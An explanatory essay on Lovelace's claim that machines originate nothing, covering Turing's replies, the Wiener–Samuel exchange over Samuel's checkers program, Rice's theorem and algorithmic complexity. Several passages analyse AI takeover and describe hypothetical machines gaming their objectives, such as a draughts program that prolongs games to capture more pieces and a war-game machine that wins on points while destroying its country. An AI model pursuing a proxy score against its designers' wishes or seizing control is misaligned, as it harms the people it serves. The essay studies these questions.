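# Can programmed machines originate anything new, or do they only carry out their designers' assumptions?

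## What does it mean to say that a machine only does what it is programmed to do?

The claim that a computer can originate nothing and only does what people tell it to do goes back to Ada Lovelace (1815–1852), an English countess who studied mathematics. Her only published paper, from 1843, describes the Analytical Engine, a steam-driven mechanical general-purpose computer that the English mathematician Charles Babbage began to design in the mid-1830s but never built.

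Punched cards were to control the Engine, as they already controlled the weaving of patterned cloth on the Jacquard loom. Some cards would set the operation, such as addition or division. Others would select the columns of numbered discs that supplied the numbers and received the results. Babbage called the part that held the numbers the store and the part that did the arithmetic the mill. Hollings, Martin and Rice (2018), in *Ada Lovelace and the Analytical Engine*, put the mill at fifteen feet tall and the store at twenty feet long, with room for a hundred numbers of fifty digits each. The design also allowed the machine to take one of two next steps, depending on a value it had already calculated.

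Babbage lectured on the design in Turin in 1840. Luigi Menabrea, an Italian military engineer in the audience, published an account of it in French two years later. Lovelace translated that account into English and, at Babbage's suggestion, added seven notes, lettered A to G, which together ran longer than the original. In Note G, she comments on Menabrea's remark that the machine does not reflect but carries out what an intelligence has conceived.

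In *Notes by the Translator*, Lovelace begins Note G by warning against "exaggerated ideas" of what the Engine could do. People tend to overrate something new, she wrote, and then underrate it once they find that they expected too much. She then wrote the famous lines "The Analytical Engine has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." She didn't use the word "only" in the second sentence, but she more or less implied it in the next, where she wrote that the Engine can follow mathematical analysis but has "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths".

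Lovelace did not think that people had to know the Engine's answers in advance. In Note F she stressed that the Engine could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, provided that people knew the series of operations required. She thought this might be the machine's most valuable feature. Adrian Rice (2024), in *An Enchantress of Number?*, quotes a letter of July 1843 in which she explains that she wanted the Bernoulli numbers (a sequence of fractions that turns up in many parts of mathematics) as her worked example because the Engine would reach them "without having been worked out by human head & hands first". She also added a footnote to Menabrea's statement that the machine must exclude all trial and guesswork, telling readers not to take it too strictly, since the Engine could detect which of several contingencies had occurred and proceed accordingly.

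So what people had to know, on her account, was the method. The answer could be news to everybody.

### Written programs and trained models

Her condition holds for any program that a person writes by hand. For example, a programmer who writes a draughts program decides what makes a position good (some points for a piece, more for a king, some for holding the centre) and how many moves ahead the program should search, then types all of this in. If the program makes an odd move, the programmer can find the line of code responsible.

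Another way to get a draughts program is to train one. Engineers write code for the rules and set up a large formula that takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move. These probabilities depend on the formula's weights, which are numerical parameters, perhaps millions of them. The weights start with random values, so the program plays nonsense at first. It then plays against itself. After each game, a small piece of code awards 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and the training procedure shifts every weight a little to make the winning side's moves more probable in similar positions and the losing side's moves less probable. After enough games, the program may play very well.

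The objective is the score or reward that a learning or search process is set to increase, in this case the average points per game. The evaluator is the part of a system that checks or scores candidate outputs, here the code that awards points based on the final position. Training is the automatic adjustment of the weights to fit data or raise an objective. Reinforcement learning, the kind of training used here, works by trial and makes behaviour that scores higher on the objective more likely.

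People wrote the training procedure and the objective, and they chose the data, deciding that the program should learn from its own games rather than from records of human ones. But no one wrote the weights, which determine the program's behaviour. An engineer can print out every weight and still not find a line that explains an odd move.

A language model is a trained model of the same general sort. It is first trained to predict text, by assigning a high probability to the word that actually came next in a passage. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. One model that learns from plain text can now translate, correct grammar and summarise. *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025), a Spanish survey, contrasts this with earlier practice, in which developers had to design, train and adjust a separate system for each task, using specially collected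 and labelled data. Engineers call such a model an agent when it takes actions towards a goal, for example by running commands on a computer. This usage does not settle whether the system acts on its own in a philosophical sense.

This makes Lovelace's sentence hard to apply. The engineers know how to order the training, but they may not know how to order the play, and some may be poor draughts players themselves. Whether the machine does "whatever we know how to order it to perform" depends on whether the training or the play counts as the order.

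### Five claims in one sentence

"It only does what it is programmed to do" can mean at least five different things. The labels in the table are coined for this report and are not established terms in philosophy or computer science.

| Reading | The claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | Every step of the machine follows from its program, its inputs and its physical state | A step with some other source |
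| Foresight | The designers know, or could readily know, what the program will lead to | A result they did not expect and had no easy way to work out |
| Content | Nothing comes out of the machine that people did not put in | An output that was in neither the program nor the data |
| Framework | The machine works only within the concepts, measurements and criteria its designers chose | The machine replaces one of these with another |
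| Aims | Whatever the machine pursues is what its designers wanted, or derives from it | The machine pursues something that they did not want |

Suppose the trained draughts program, partway through its training, starts to give up two pieces early in the game for a position that it wins twenty moves later. Suppose also that no human player, including the engineers, has ever seen the idea.

The orders reading still holds here, because each move follows from the weights, the position on the board and perhaps a random number from the computer's generator. It would also hold if the program had played badly, since a machine can follow its orders and still make any number of errors. Lovelace allowed in Note A that the cards might give the Engine wrong orders. The fourth operation in her own published table divides two quantities the wrong way round, so an Engine that followed the table faithfully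 would have ended with a wrong number. The orders reading is very hard to deny of any digital computer, but you learn very little about a particular machine from it, because it holds for every program that anyone could run.

The foresight reading fails, at least in detail. The engineers foresaw that the program would be a strong player, but they did not foresee the sacrifice. They could have discovered it by running the program, but then they would have learned it from the machine. Alan Turing, who answered Lovelace in 1950, took her objection in roughly this sense, as the claim that a machine can never surprise us.

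The content reading is false of this program if "put in" has its ordinary sense, because nobody supplied the sacrifice. One can say that the sacrifice was put in from the beginning in a broader sense, since the rules of draughts already settle whether it works. Lovelace made a similar point about mathematics in Note A, where she wrote that once a few fundamental relations are true, other combinations must follow from them, without limit. But if that is enough for putting something in, then whoever first wrote down the rules of draughts put in every good game played since, and human champions would have added nothing.

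The framework reading holds, because people supplied the board, the legal moves and the aim of winning, and the sacrifice is a new result within that framework. A fundamental change would alter the framework itself, as when a player decides that draughts ends in a draw too often and changes the rules, or stops caring about wins and plays for beautiful positions. The training procedure described above gives the program no way to do either. However, the weights may come to respond to some feature of positions that the engineers had no name for, perhaps a certain pattern of blocked pieces, and it is not obvious whether this is a new concept or another result reached with the old ones.

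A version of the framework reading already existed in the 1840s. Lovelace thought that the Engine might compose elaborate music if the relations between pitched sounds could be expressed in a form it could operate on. The pieces might well be new, but the terms in which the machine handled them would not be its own. For a similar reason, Menabrea thought that the machine could not interpret its results unless the interpretation could itself be written in the symbols the machine used.

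On the aims reading, the program looks well behaved so far, because it plays to win and the engineers wanted it to win. ("Pursues" need mean only that the program's moves tend reliably towards some result.) But if the engineers use a convenient substitute for winning and award a point for every piece captured, training may produce a program that drags out games it could have finished, because a longer game offers more pieces to take. The program has broken no order, and its objective is exactly the one they wrote down, but that objective isn't what they wanted. A defender of the aims reading could reply that the piece-collecting does derive from the engineers' wishes, since they chose the score for the sake of winning. It does, but an aim can come from a wish without serving it, and stretching "derives" to cover such cases removes most of the reason for making the claim.

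### Holding one reading and dropping another

It follows that a person can accept the orders reading and reject foresight, or give up content and keep framework, without contradiction. People do this quite often, and it is not always clear that they have noticed. Rice describes a casual experiment in which he asked ChatGPT, a widely used language model, for a limerick about Ada Lovelace, on two separate occasions. He grants that the program "originated" two brand-new limericks. He then rules that it failed all the same, because it did exactly what he had instructed it to do. The first remark gives up the content reading, or something near it, and the second falls back on orders, in a loose sense in which the orders come from the user. But his instruction fixed a verse form and a subject and none of the words. A human poet who accepted the same commission would fail by the same standard. (Rice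 himself calls the experiment very unscientific.)

The opposite mistake is to treat surprise as proof of novelty. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) discusses using language models to sort material such as interviews into themes. It treats the complaint that these models "only replicate patterns" as a descendant of Lovelace's objection, and replies that researchers who use the models are often surprised by what they find. However, the researchers are surprised that the models pick out themes that human researchers had also identified. This is evidence against the foresight reading but not against the content reading, since the themes were not new.

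*Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) comes closer to the content reading when it describes a language model's knowledge as "exogenous to the system", meaning that it came from outside rather than from the model's own experience. This claim about origin is hard to dispute for a model trained on human text. But it does not show that the model cannot produce anything new by combining what it took in, just as the origin of the rules of draughts does not show that there are no new games to play.

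### Which readings bear on takeover

Takeover here means that machines gain control of people's affairs and people cannot take it back. People have often offered Lovelace's claim as reassurance that this will not happen, but whether it is reassuring depends on which reading is meant. The orders reading is irrelevant, because it would be true whether or not a machine took control. The foresight reading matters a great deal, because designers who knew what their program would lead to could decline to run it. The aims reading matters at least as much, because if it held, a machine would seek control only because of somebody's wishes.

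The content and framework readings bear on the question less directly. They limit what a machine could come up with, but that may not stop it from taking control, because doing so may not require a new idea. People have already written down many ways of getting power over others, and a machine could use them without adding anything or questioning the score it was given. Even the aims reading is less reassuring than it seems, because the designer whose wishes the machine carries out may want control.

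## Why was the claim used to calm fears of machines taking over?

Samuel Butler (1835–1902), an English writer who farmed sheep in New Zealand as a young man, predicted in 1863 that machines would come to rule over people. He made the prediction in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, signed "Cellarius". He had recently read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and he treated machines as a new kingdom of life developing far faster than plants or animals. People kept giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power". He thought this power would eventually do for machines what intellect had done for humans, and that people would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

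Butler expected the machines to treat people well, since they would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. He thought machines were gaining ground without a revolt, because more people every day spent their lives tending and improving them, believing it was in their own interest. He ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he wrote, the objection proved that people's servitude had already begun.

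It is unclear how seriously Butler meant this. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, notes that commentators disagree about whether he wanted to support Darwin's theory or criticise it. In an 1865 essay he described machines as extra human limbs rather than rivals. He returned to the darker view in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which includes a three-chapter treatise on the danger of machines. Its fictional author argues that human actions have causes too, that people call an action spontaneous only when they don't know its causes, and that the difference between a human life and a machine's is more of degree than of kind.

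Butler's prediction does not require machines to originate anything, because people supply their self-acting power. A reader could believe that machines produce only what people put into them and still find the prediction plausible. But people later used that belief to dismiss him.

### Giant brains and dimwitted servants

The electronic computer made the fear more pressing. Ensmenger (2010), in *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry*, traces some of the early alarm to Edmund Berkeley, a computer consultant whose 1949 book, the first popular one about computers, called them "giant brains". A year later Time magazine ran a cover story on whether man could build a superman. In the early 1950s IBM, which was coming to dominate the computer industry, began to reassure the public that computers were not about to take over the world's affairs.

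Ensmenger counts the romantic comedy *Desk Set* (1957) as part of this effort. IBM partly sponsored the film and supplied the equipment and operators. Spencer Tracy plays an efficiency expert who installs a computer in a broadcasting company's reference library, and Katharine Hepburn plays the librarian who suspects he wants to replace her and her staff. The computer, nicknamed Emmy, malfunctions when a technician asks it about the island of "Curfew" instead of Corfu, and a bobby pin fixes it. Ensmenger sums up the message as "useful but dimwitted servants, and unlikely masters".

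The plot is less soothing than that. According to Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains*, the computer fires the whole research staff, the head of the network and the Tracy character, who isn't on the payroll. It's a joke, but presumably nobody at the network wanted that result, and the machine didn't need to be clever to produce it.

The Penn State article describes research by Charles Yood, then a doctoral candidate in history, who in 2000 came across boxes of cartoons, magazine articles and press releases about "giant brains" in IBM's archives. He found that the fear had forced the industry into a full-scale public relations campaign, which included testimony before Congress. But the campaign he describes was mainly about jobs. He cites a 1961 Bureau of Labor Statistics study of 20 companies, which found that installing a large computer had affected 2,800 employees, only nine of whom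 lost their jobs. Yood thinks the number is a bit misleading, because some companies moved people to other departments and waited for female employees to marry or become pregnant. Layoff figures don't address Butler's fear of machines taking over, so most of this material shows the industry calming a different fear.

The two fears did overlap, though. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper page with a headline in which IBM experts say electronic brains offer no threat of taking over man's world. The companies also had a commercial reason to deny both fears, because a machine that only follows instructions is easier to sell to a nervous office than one that thinks. Yood thinks the "giant brain" image was perhaps the biggest reason computers were slow to reach their potential in business.

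### Wiener's case against the reassurance

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In December 1959 he lectured on the dangers of automation at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and the journal Science published the lecture in May 1960.

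Wiener (1960) begins *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* with a belief he attributes to the man in the street, that machines cannot be original and so nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. People often infer that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, who can step in at any time and change what it does. They conclude that Butler was wrong to fear machines taking over and that the dangers are imaginary.

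Wiener rejected all of this. But even if machines produce nothing new, that only weakly supports the conclusion that people can always intervene. A person can supply everything needed to start a fire and still be unable to put it out.

Wiener's own thesis was that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this may make them both effective and dangerous. His main evidence was a program that played checkers. The simplest game-playing machines score each move using fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained and mobility. A learning machine periodically reviews its past games, works out which weights would have best matched the won games, and then plays on with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such machines could play markedly better than the person who had programmed them. He conceded that they could consider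 only the factors they had been given, and that they were clumsy in the endgame because they used the same strategy throughout. But he thought that they showed originality in their tactics and even in the weighting of their strategy, and that they had escaped "from the completely effective control" of their makers.

Wiener put more weight on time. He granted that people can eventually understand any machine they build, but thought this might happen long after the machine had finished its task, or even generations later. Until then, an off switch would be of little use because people wouldn't know when to press it. He compared people in this position to a driver who sees the wall only when the car has reached it, too late to brake, and to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work well but who cannot stand because no signals tell them where their limbs are.

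The delay matters because machines pursue the goals they are given literally. Wiener recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he cannot make it stop. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might likewise bankrupt its owner by piling up six months of unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production. In his most serious example, people train a machine for nuclear war on war games, because there can be no experience of a real nuclear war. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the country.

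None of these machines disobeys anyone. Wiener had made the same point in a 1949 essay for the New York Times, which its editor turned down. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* reports that he predicted machines would do what people asked even when they should have asked for something else. IBM offered this obedience as a comfort, but Wiener saw it as a large part of the danger.

These examples depend on nobody checking in time. An owner who walked through his warehouse once a week would not end up with six months of surplus bottles. The argument is therefore strong for machines that act too fast to follow or whose actions can't be undone, and much weaker for slow machines whose results are easy to see.

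Wiener also compared machines to slaves. Owners want a slave to be intelligent enough to help them but also subservient, and Wiener argued that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters, and he thought that machines operating at a higher level would bring the dominance Butler foresaw closer. This is the least convincing part of the article, because a Greek slave had wishes of his own before he was enslaved, and Wiener gave no reason to think that a machine acquires wishes by becoming more capable. He also thought that the brain would remain better than the machine at some level for a long time.

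### The man who wrote the checkers program

Science printed a reply that September from Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program at IBM. According to the Centre for Computing History's *Arthur Lee Samuel*, IBM's president, Thomas Watson Sr., predicted that demonstrating the program would raise the company's stock by 15 points, and it did.

Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article for Fortune magazine, explains how the program worked. Samuel stored a model of the board in the computer and had the program look ahead at each possible move, the opponent's replies and its own answers. He put the number of choices in a full game at about 10<sup>40</sup>, far too many to search, so the program had to stop after some number of moves and estimate how good the resulting position was. Two routines allowed it to improve. One stored past positions and how they had turned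 out, so the program did not have to work them out again. The other adjusted how it judged positions it had not seen.

As a made-up example of the second routine, suppose that the program scores a position by giving 10 points for each piece it is ahead and 1 point for each extra move it has available. A position in which it is one piece behind but has eight more moves than its opponent scores −10 + 8 = −2, so the program avoids it. If experience leads the program to raise the value of each extra move to 4 points, the same position scores −10 + 32 = 22. The program will now give up a piece to reach that position, although nobody told it to sacrifice anything. People chose the two factors and wrote the rule for adjusting their weights, but the number 4 came from the games.

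The two men agreed on roughly these facts. Wiener focused on the number 4 and the sacrifice, which the programmer had not supplied and might not have expected, while Samuel focused on the factors and the rule for adjusting them, which he had supplied himself. Samuel told Burck that the program beat him without using any information or technique unknown to people. It won, he said, because its memory, accuracy and speed let it complete a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" in a few seconds that would take a person years.

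Samuel's reply in Science was blunter. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in". In the longer passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he allowed an exception for the occasional malfunction. He argued that the intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions" that the machine derives from these by following the programmer's rules. In the made-up example, the programmer intends to win, and the apparent intention to give up a piece is subsidiary to that. Samuel said that the machine can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed, and that to think otherwise is to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later answered this argument.

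Samuel was right about much of this. His program did not want to win the way a person does, and it could only play checkers. Wiener's remark about escaping control also sounds stronger than the facts allow, because Samuel could lose every game to the program and still switch it off whenever he liked. However, the phrase "derived from the programmer's intentions" is broader than Samuel needed. It also covers the surplus of bottles, which derives from the owner's intention to make money through a rule that he approved.

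### Three fears in 1964

Samuel continued to make the case. The summary of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, opens by describing the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two years later, Burck divided the public's worries about computers into three kinds and used Samuel as a main source on the second.

The first fear was that computers would cause intolerable unemployment, which Burck considered mistaken and had dealt with elsewhere. The second was that computers would become so intelligent, even creative, that most people would be left with a humiliating, inferior role. The third was that computers would give such neat answers that people would hand over decisions they ought to make themselves, including moral ones.

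Samuel answered the second fear by arguing that people's own understanding limited what machines could do. He thought that it took more intelligence, or at least more understanding, to teach a machine to be intelligent than to do the intelligent thing oneself. He expected programs that would change their own rules, or change the way they changed them, and machines that would design more powerful machines. But he thought no machine would do any of this until people had shown it how, which would require them to understand more, so people would necessarily stay ahead of the machines.

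The checkers program is evidence against part of this. Samuel knew how to make a program improve, but he did not understand checkers well enough to beat it. If that kind of knowledge is enough, people can build a machine that surpasses them in a field without first getting better at it themselves.

Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that would act independently of people. Researchers were already building devices with connections that grew stronger automatically after successful responses. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, had built the best known of these, the Perceptron, which was learning to recognise letters and numbers. Samuel granted that such methods might in theory produce an independent machine. But nobody knew enough about how the brain's cells connect, so he put the odds at about the same as those of every American having a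 heart attack on the same night.

Burck added an estimate by others that copying the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. But his own figures for the brain, ten billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, give about $10.5 billion at those prices, roughly a hundred million times less. The cost would reach a quintillion only if every cell connected to every other. Samuel's argument from ignorance was better, but it assumed that people would have to copy the brain's wiring. Engineers who train a modern language model do not copy any wiring, and they let an automatic procedure set the connection strengths, as Rosenblatt did.

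Samuel's argument does not address the third fear, and for some people the claim that machines only follow their programs made that fear worse. Ulric Neisser, a psychologist whom Burck quotes, argued that if machines thought as people do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. He was worried because a human decision maker is supposed to do the right thing in unexpected circumstances, while a computer can deal only with situations its programmer anticipated. David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, writing in Science, had warned that military computers would react so fast that the people nominally in charge would have no time to judge anything.

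Burck replied that such warnings were evidence that people would take care, and that a company that left its judgment to a machine would lose to smarter competitors. The argument about competition holds only while machines make worse decisions than people. If machines decide better, or merely faster and well enough, competition will push companies to hand more decisions over to them, which is close to what Butler described in 1863.

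### Where Wiener and Samuel talked past each other

The two men agreed more about the five readings of "it only does what it is programmed to do" than the tone of their exchange suggests. Neither went through the readings one by one, so some entries in the table are inferences from what they wrote.

| Reading | Wiener | Samuel |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | Accepts it, and thinks that literal obedience is dangerous | Accepts it |
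| Foresight | Rejects it, because understanding may come too late to be of use | Accepts it for the method but not for every move |
| Content | Rejects it | Accepts it, and counts whatever follows from the programmer's rules as put in |
| Framework | Accepts it for the machines of 1960 but sees no definite limit for later ones | Allows that a machine could change its rules, but only once people have shown it how |
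| Aims | Accepts that people supply the purpose but denies that it must be the one they want | Accepts it |

Samuel and Wiener openly disagreed about content, and much of that disagreement came from the phrase "put in". Samuel meant that people supply the method. That can be true of a program even if Wiener was also right that people do not supply, and may not know, what the method leads to.

Without noticing, Samuel came close to conceding Wiener's point about foresight. He said that a person would need years to do the program's analysis, and he meant this to show that only its speed was superhuman. But if it takes years to check what a machine does in seconds, nobody can check it before it acts, which was Wiener's reason for worrying.

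Samuel also spent much of his reply denying that machines have a will, which Wiener had not claimed. The bottle factory and the war machine in Wiener's article do their damage without one. Wiener was partly to blame for the misunderstanding, because his many references to genies and slaves could easily make readers think he was talking about a will.

Samuel returned to the dispute two decades later, in comments on a paper that Wiener had written in 1952. Samuel (1981) accused the later Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and praised the earlier Wiener as level-headed. This story of a late decline does not fit the rejected essay of 1949, which ends by warning that people can be humble or "be arrogant and die". Samuel quoted with approval Wiener's statement from 1952 that the danger of machines does not come from an independent will, but is only that of "a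 material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel thought that this was still true and that critics were blaming the computer for human failings. Wiener could have agreed about the blame, but that would not remove the danger, because the owner of the bottle factory goes bankrupt whether he or the machine is at fault.

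## Can a program produce something its designer neither foresaw nor put in?

Alan Turing answered Lovelace in print ten years before Wiener and Samuel argued over what comes out of a machine. Turing (1912–1954), an English mathematician, worked out in 1936 what a general-purpose computer could and could not do, and by 1950 he was programming a real one at Manchester. His replies mostly concern the foresight reading. Testing the content reading requires a way to measure what people put into a machine and what comes out, and mathematicians developed one only in the 1960s.

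### Turing's replies

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) treated Lovelace's claim as one of nine objections to the idea that machines can think. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had described the machines of her day. Her evidence gave her no reason to believe that a machine could think for itself, but it didn't prove that none could.

Turing then considered two variants of the objection. One is that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked who could be certain that his own original work had not grown from a seed that teaching planted in him, or followed from well-known general principles. This is a fair question, but it only puts people and machines on the same footing, without showing that either produces anything new.

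Turing preferred the version of Lovelace's objection in which a machine can never take us by surprise, because he could answer it from experience. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he wrote. Usually he had hurriedly worked out what to expect, assumed that two voltages were the same, and forgotten the assumption by the time he ran the experiment. He thought that people who deny such surprises wrongly assume that a mind that takes in a fact takes in all its consequences at once, so that working them out has no value. Someone can know the rules of chess, for example, without knowing whether White can force a win.

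The voltages are a weak example, since a more careful colleague would have expected the result. Turing gave a better one later in the article, when he returned to Lovelace. He estimated that at his own pace, about a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people would need fifty years to write a program that could pass for an adult in conversation. He proposed instead to write a program for a child's mind, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and then teach it. The machine would become more likely to repeat whatever it had done just before the teacher sent a reward signal, and less likely to repeat what it had done just before a punishment signal. Engineers now call this reinforcement learning. Turing had built one such machine and taught it a few things, but he admitted that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

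Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though the teacher might still predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer wants a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing thought that Lovelace's sentence looked strange once people began to teach machines.

Turing gave a clearer answer in a 1951 BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* He agreed that Lovelace had described how people actually used computers. A mathematician plans the whole calculation in advance and is happier the less doubt there is about what will happen. But Turing rejected the "only" that readers are tempted to add to her sentence. He accepted that a machine can do only what people order it to do, since anything else would be a mechanical fault, but said that people need not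 know the consequences of their orders, just as a person can plant a seed without understanding germination. If a program led to something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he was inclined to say that "the machine had originated something", rather than that the behaviour was implicit in the program and the originality was all the programmer's.

Turing therefore distinguished the orders reading, which he accepted, from the foresight reading, which he rejected. The seed is an awkward example, though, because a gardener who knows nothing about germination still knows that a bean grows into a bean plant. Likewise, a teacher who doesn't know what goes on inside the machine may still be able to foresee what it will do.

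### Knowing the rules without knowing the results

People can also understand a mechanism completely without being able to predict its results. The American computer scientist Christopher Langton devised a well-known small example in the 1980s. An "ant" starts on a grid of white squares, and its program has only two rules. On a white square, it turns right, paints the square black and moves forward one square. On a black square, it turns left, paints the square white and moves forward one square.

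For the first few hundred steps the ant makes small patterns, some of them symmetrical. It then makes a disorderly blot for roughly 10,000 steps before falling into a cycle of 104 steps that moves it two squares along a diagonal. It repeats this cycle forever, leaving a regular stripe that people call the highway. Neither rule describes a highway, and people found it by running the program. They have since tried many other starting patterns with a finite number of black squares. The ant has built a highway every time anyone followed it for long enough, but nobody has proved that it always will.

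Whether the foresight reading holds for the ant depends on what we ask about it. Anyone with a computer can quickly find out what the ant does on a white grid, so its designer could easily know that. Nobody knows what it does on every possible grid, even though both of its rules are known.

In the early 1950s, the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result, known as Rice's theorem. It covers any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as the property concerns what a program does and not how its text is written. For any such property, no single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether the program has it. Turing's 1950 article already contained an example. No machine can correctly answer, for every machine described to it, whether that machine will ever reply "Yes" to any question.

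No checker can tell, for every program, whether it ever prints the word "yes". If one could, we could find out whether any program P ever finishes by applying the checker to a new program that runs P with its printing switched off and then, if P finishes, prints "yes". But Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it finishes. If there were such a procedure, someone could write a program that applies it to the program's own text and then does the opposite, running for ever if the answer is "it will stop" and stopping if the answer is "it will run for ever". The procedure would be wrong about that program, so it cannot exist.

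People can still know what some programs will do, because the theorem is about all programs at once rather than any particular one. A program that prints the number 7 and stops is easy to predict, and engineers can prove a good deal about particular programs, especially ones they write with a proof in mind. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle someone could go through them all. But Turing put the number for the Manchester machine at about 10<sup>50,000</sup>, which is far too many to check in practice.

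The ant and the theorem show that writing a program does not by itself enable its designers to foresee what it will do. For each program, they have to prove something about it or run it and watch. Neither example shows that the designers of a particular machine lack foresight.

### Surprise and explanation

Sylvie Delacroix, a philosopher of law and ethics, objects in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality* (2021) that Turing changed the subject, since Lovelace never mentioned surprise. A machine can surprise people without originating anything. Many surprises arise only because people can't store or process enough information. Delacroix calls these trivial and contrasts them with events that lead people to question how they understand themselves or the world around them.

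One of Turing's own examples supports her. He had put a program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its reply to a number they had not tried. But Turing had written the program and could have worked out any reply by following it, so the replies were unpredictable only to people who did not know the program.

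So surprise is a fact about the observer, as Delacroix says. This does not damage Turing's reply to the foresight reading, because that reading concerns what the designers, as observers, know. But the reply does not answer the content reading. Turing expected a critic to say that his surprises came from his own creative act and that the machine deserved no credit for them. He answered that finding anything surprising takes such an act, whether the surprise comes from a man, a book or a machine. He was right, but his answer is also a reason not to use surprise as evidence that the machine contributed something.

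The Canadian philosopher Darren Abramson reads Turing more charitably. In *Turing's Responses to Two Objections* (2008), he argues that the learning machines were Turing's serious answer to Lovelace. He also finds in them a thesis about minds, roughly that nothing has a mind if its makers can predict everything it does. Turing did promise, in his reply to Lovelace, to return to the question under the heading of learning machines. He also described intelligent behaviour as a slight departure from the completely disciplined behaviour of ordinary computation. On Abramson's reading, a mind has to be unpredictable, but unpredictability isn't enough to make one. If it were enough, many useless programs would qualify, since Turing also remarked that most of the programs a person could put into a computer would produce what looks like nonsense or random behaviour.

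In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed a stricter standard than surprise. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine must produce some output through a process it can repeat, so that a hardware fluke doesn't count. Its designer, and anyone else with the designer's knowledge and resources, must be unable to use the machine's architecture, stored knowledge and core functions to explain how it produced the output. BRUTUS, a program Bringsjord and Ferrucci built to write short stories, fails the test because they can explain how it writes them.

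Turing's surprise at the voltages does not pass the test, since he could explain it as soon as he checked the circuit. But the test's results depend nearly entirely on what counts as an explanation. The engineers of the made-up draughts program that learned to sacrifice two pieces can print out every weight and multiplication that led to the sacrifice. If that is an explanation, no digital program will ever pass, and the test only restates the orders reading. If an explanation has to give a reason that a person can follow, the program may pass, but it may also pass by making a blunder that nobody can make sense of.

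Under that second standard, the verdict can also change even if the machine does not. If researchers worked out next year how the weights lead to the sacrifice, the program would no longer count as having originated it. People don't judge one another this way. A biographer who discovers where a poet got an idea has not shown that the poet was unoriginal. The standard also doesn't require the output to be new. A language model could recite a poem from its training data in a way its developers couldn't trace, and nobody would say it had originated the poem.

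### How much can come out of a program

Samuel remarked that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. His remark has an exact counterpart in mathematics, which relies on the idea of algorithmic complexity. The algorithmic complexity of a text is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints the text and then stops, in some fixed programming language. It is also called Kolmogorov complexity, after the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. A million alternating 0s and 1s have very low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because the shortest way to describe them is to list them.

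If a program *p* prints a text *x*, then

K(*x*) ≤ length of *p* + *c*

where K(*x*) is the complexity of *x* and *c* is a constant that depends on the programming language but not on *x*. The reason is simple. The program is itself a description of the text, so the shortest description can't be longer than that, apart from the cost of translating from one language to another. If the program also takes in data, the complexity of the data goes on the right-hand side as well. Random numbers count as data here.

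In this sense the content reading is true of every program, but it rules out much less than one might expect.

Suppose that a program prints every possible text of 100 characters, using the 26 letters and the space. It only has to count, so it needs just a few lines of code. It would print 27<sup>100</sup> texts, or about 10<sup>143</sup>. They would include every first line that fits from the novels of the next century and every scientific theory that can be stated in that space, along with the opposite of each theory and a vast amount of gibberish. The complete list has very low complexity, but almost every text on it has a complexity close to 475 bits. This is because there are far fewer short programs than texts, so fewer than one text in a thousand can be printed by a program shorter than 465 bits.

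So the program has printed all those theories without violating the bound, but nobody has learned anything. Someone or something still has to pick a particular text from the list, which takes 100 × log<sub>2</sub> 27, or about 475 bits of selection. A bit here is the answer to one yes-or-no question that halves the number of texts remaining. If a machine originates anything in a case like this, it does so by choosing, because producing the candidates is trivial.

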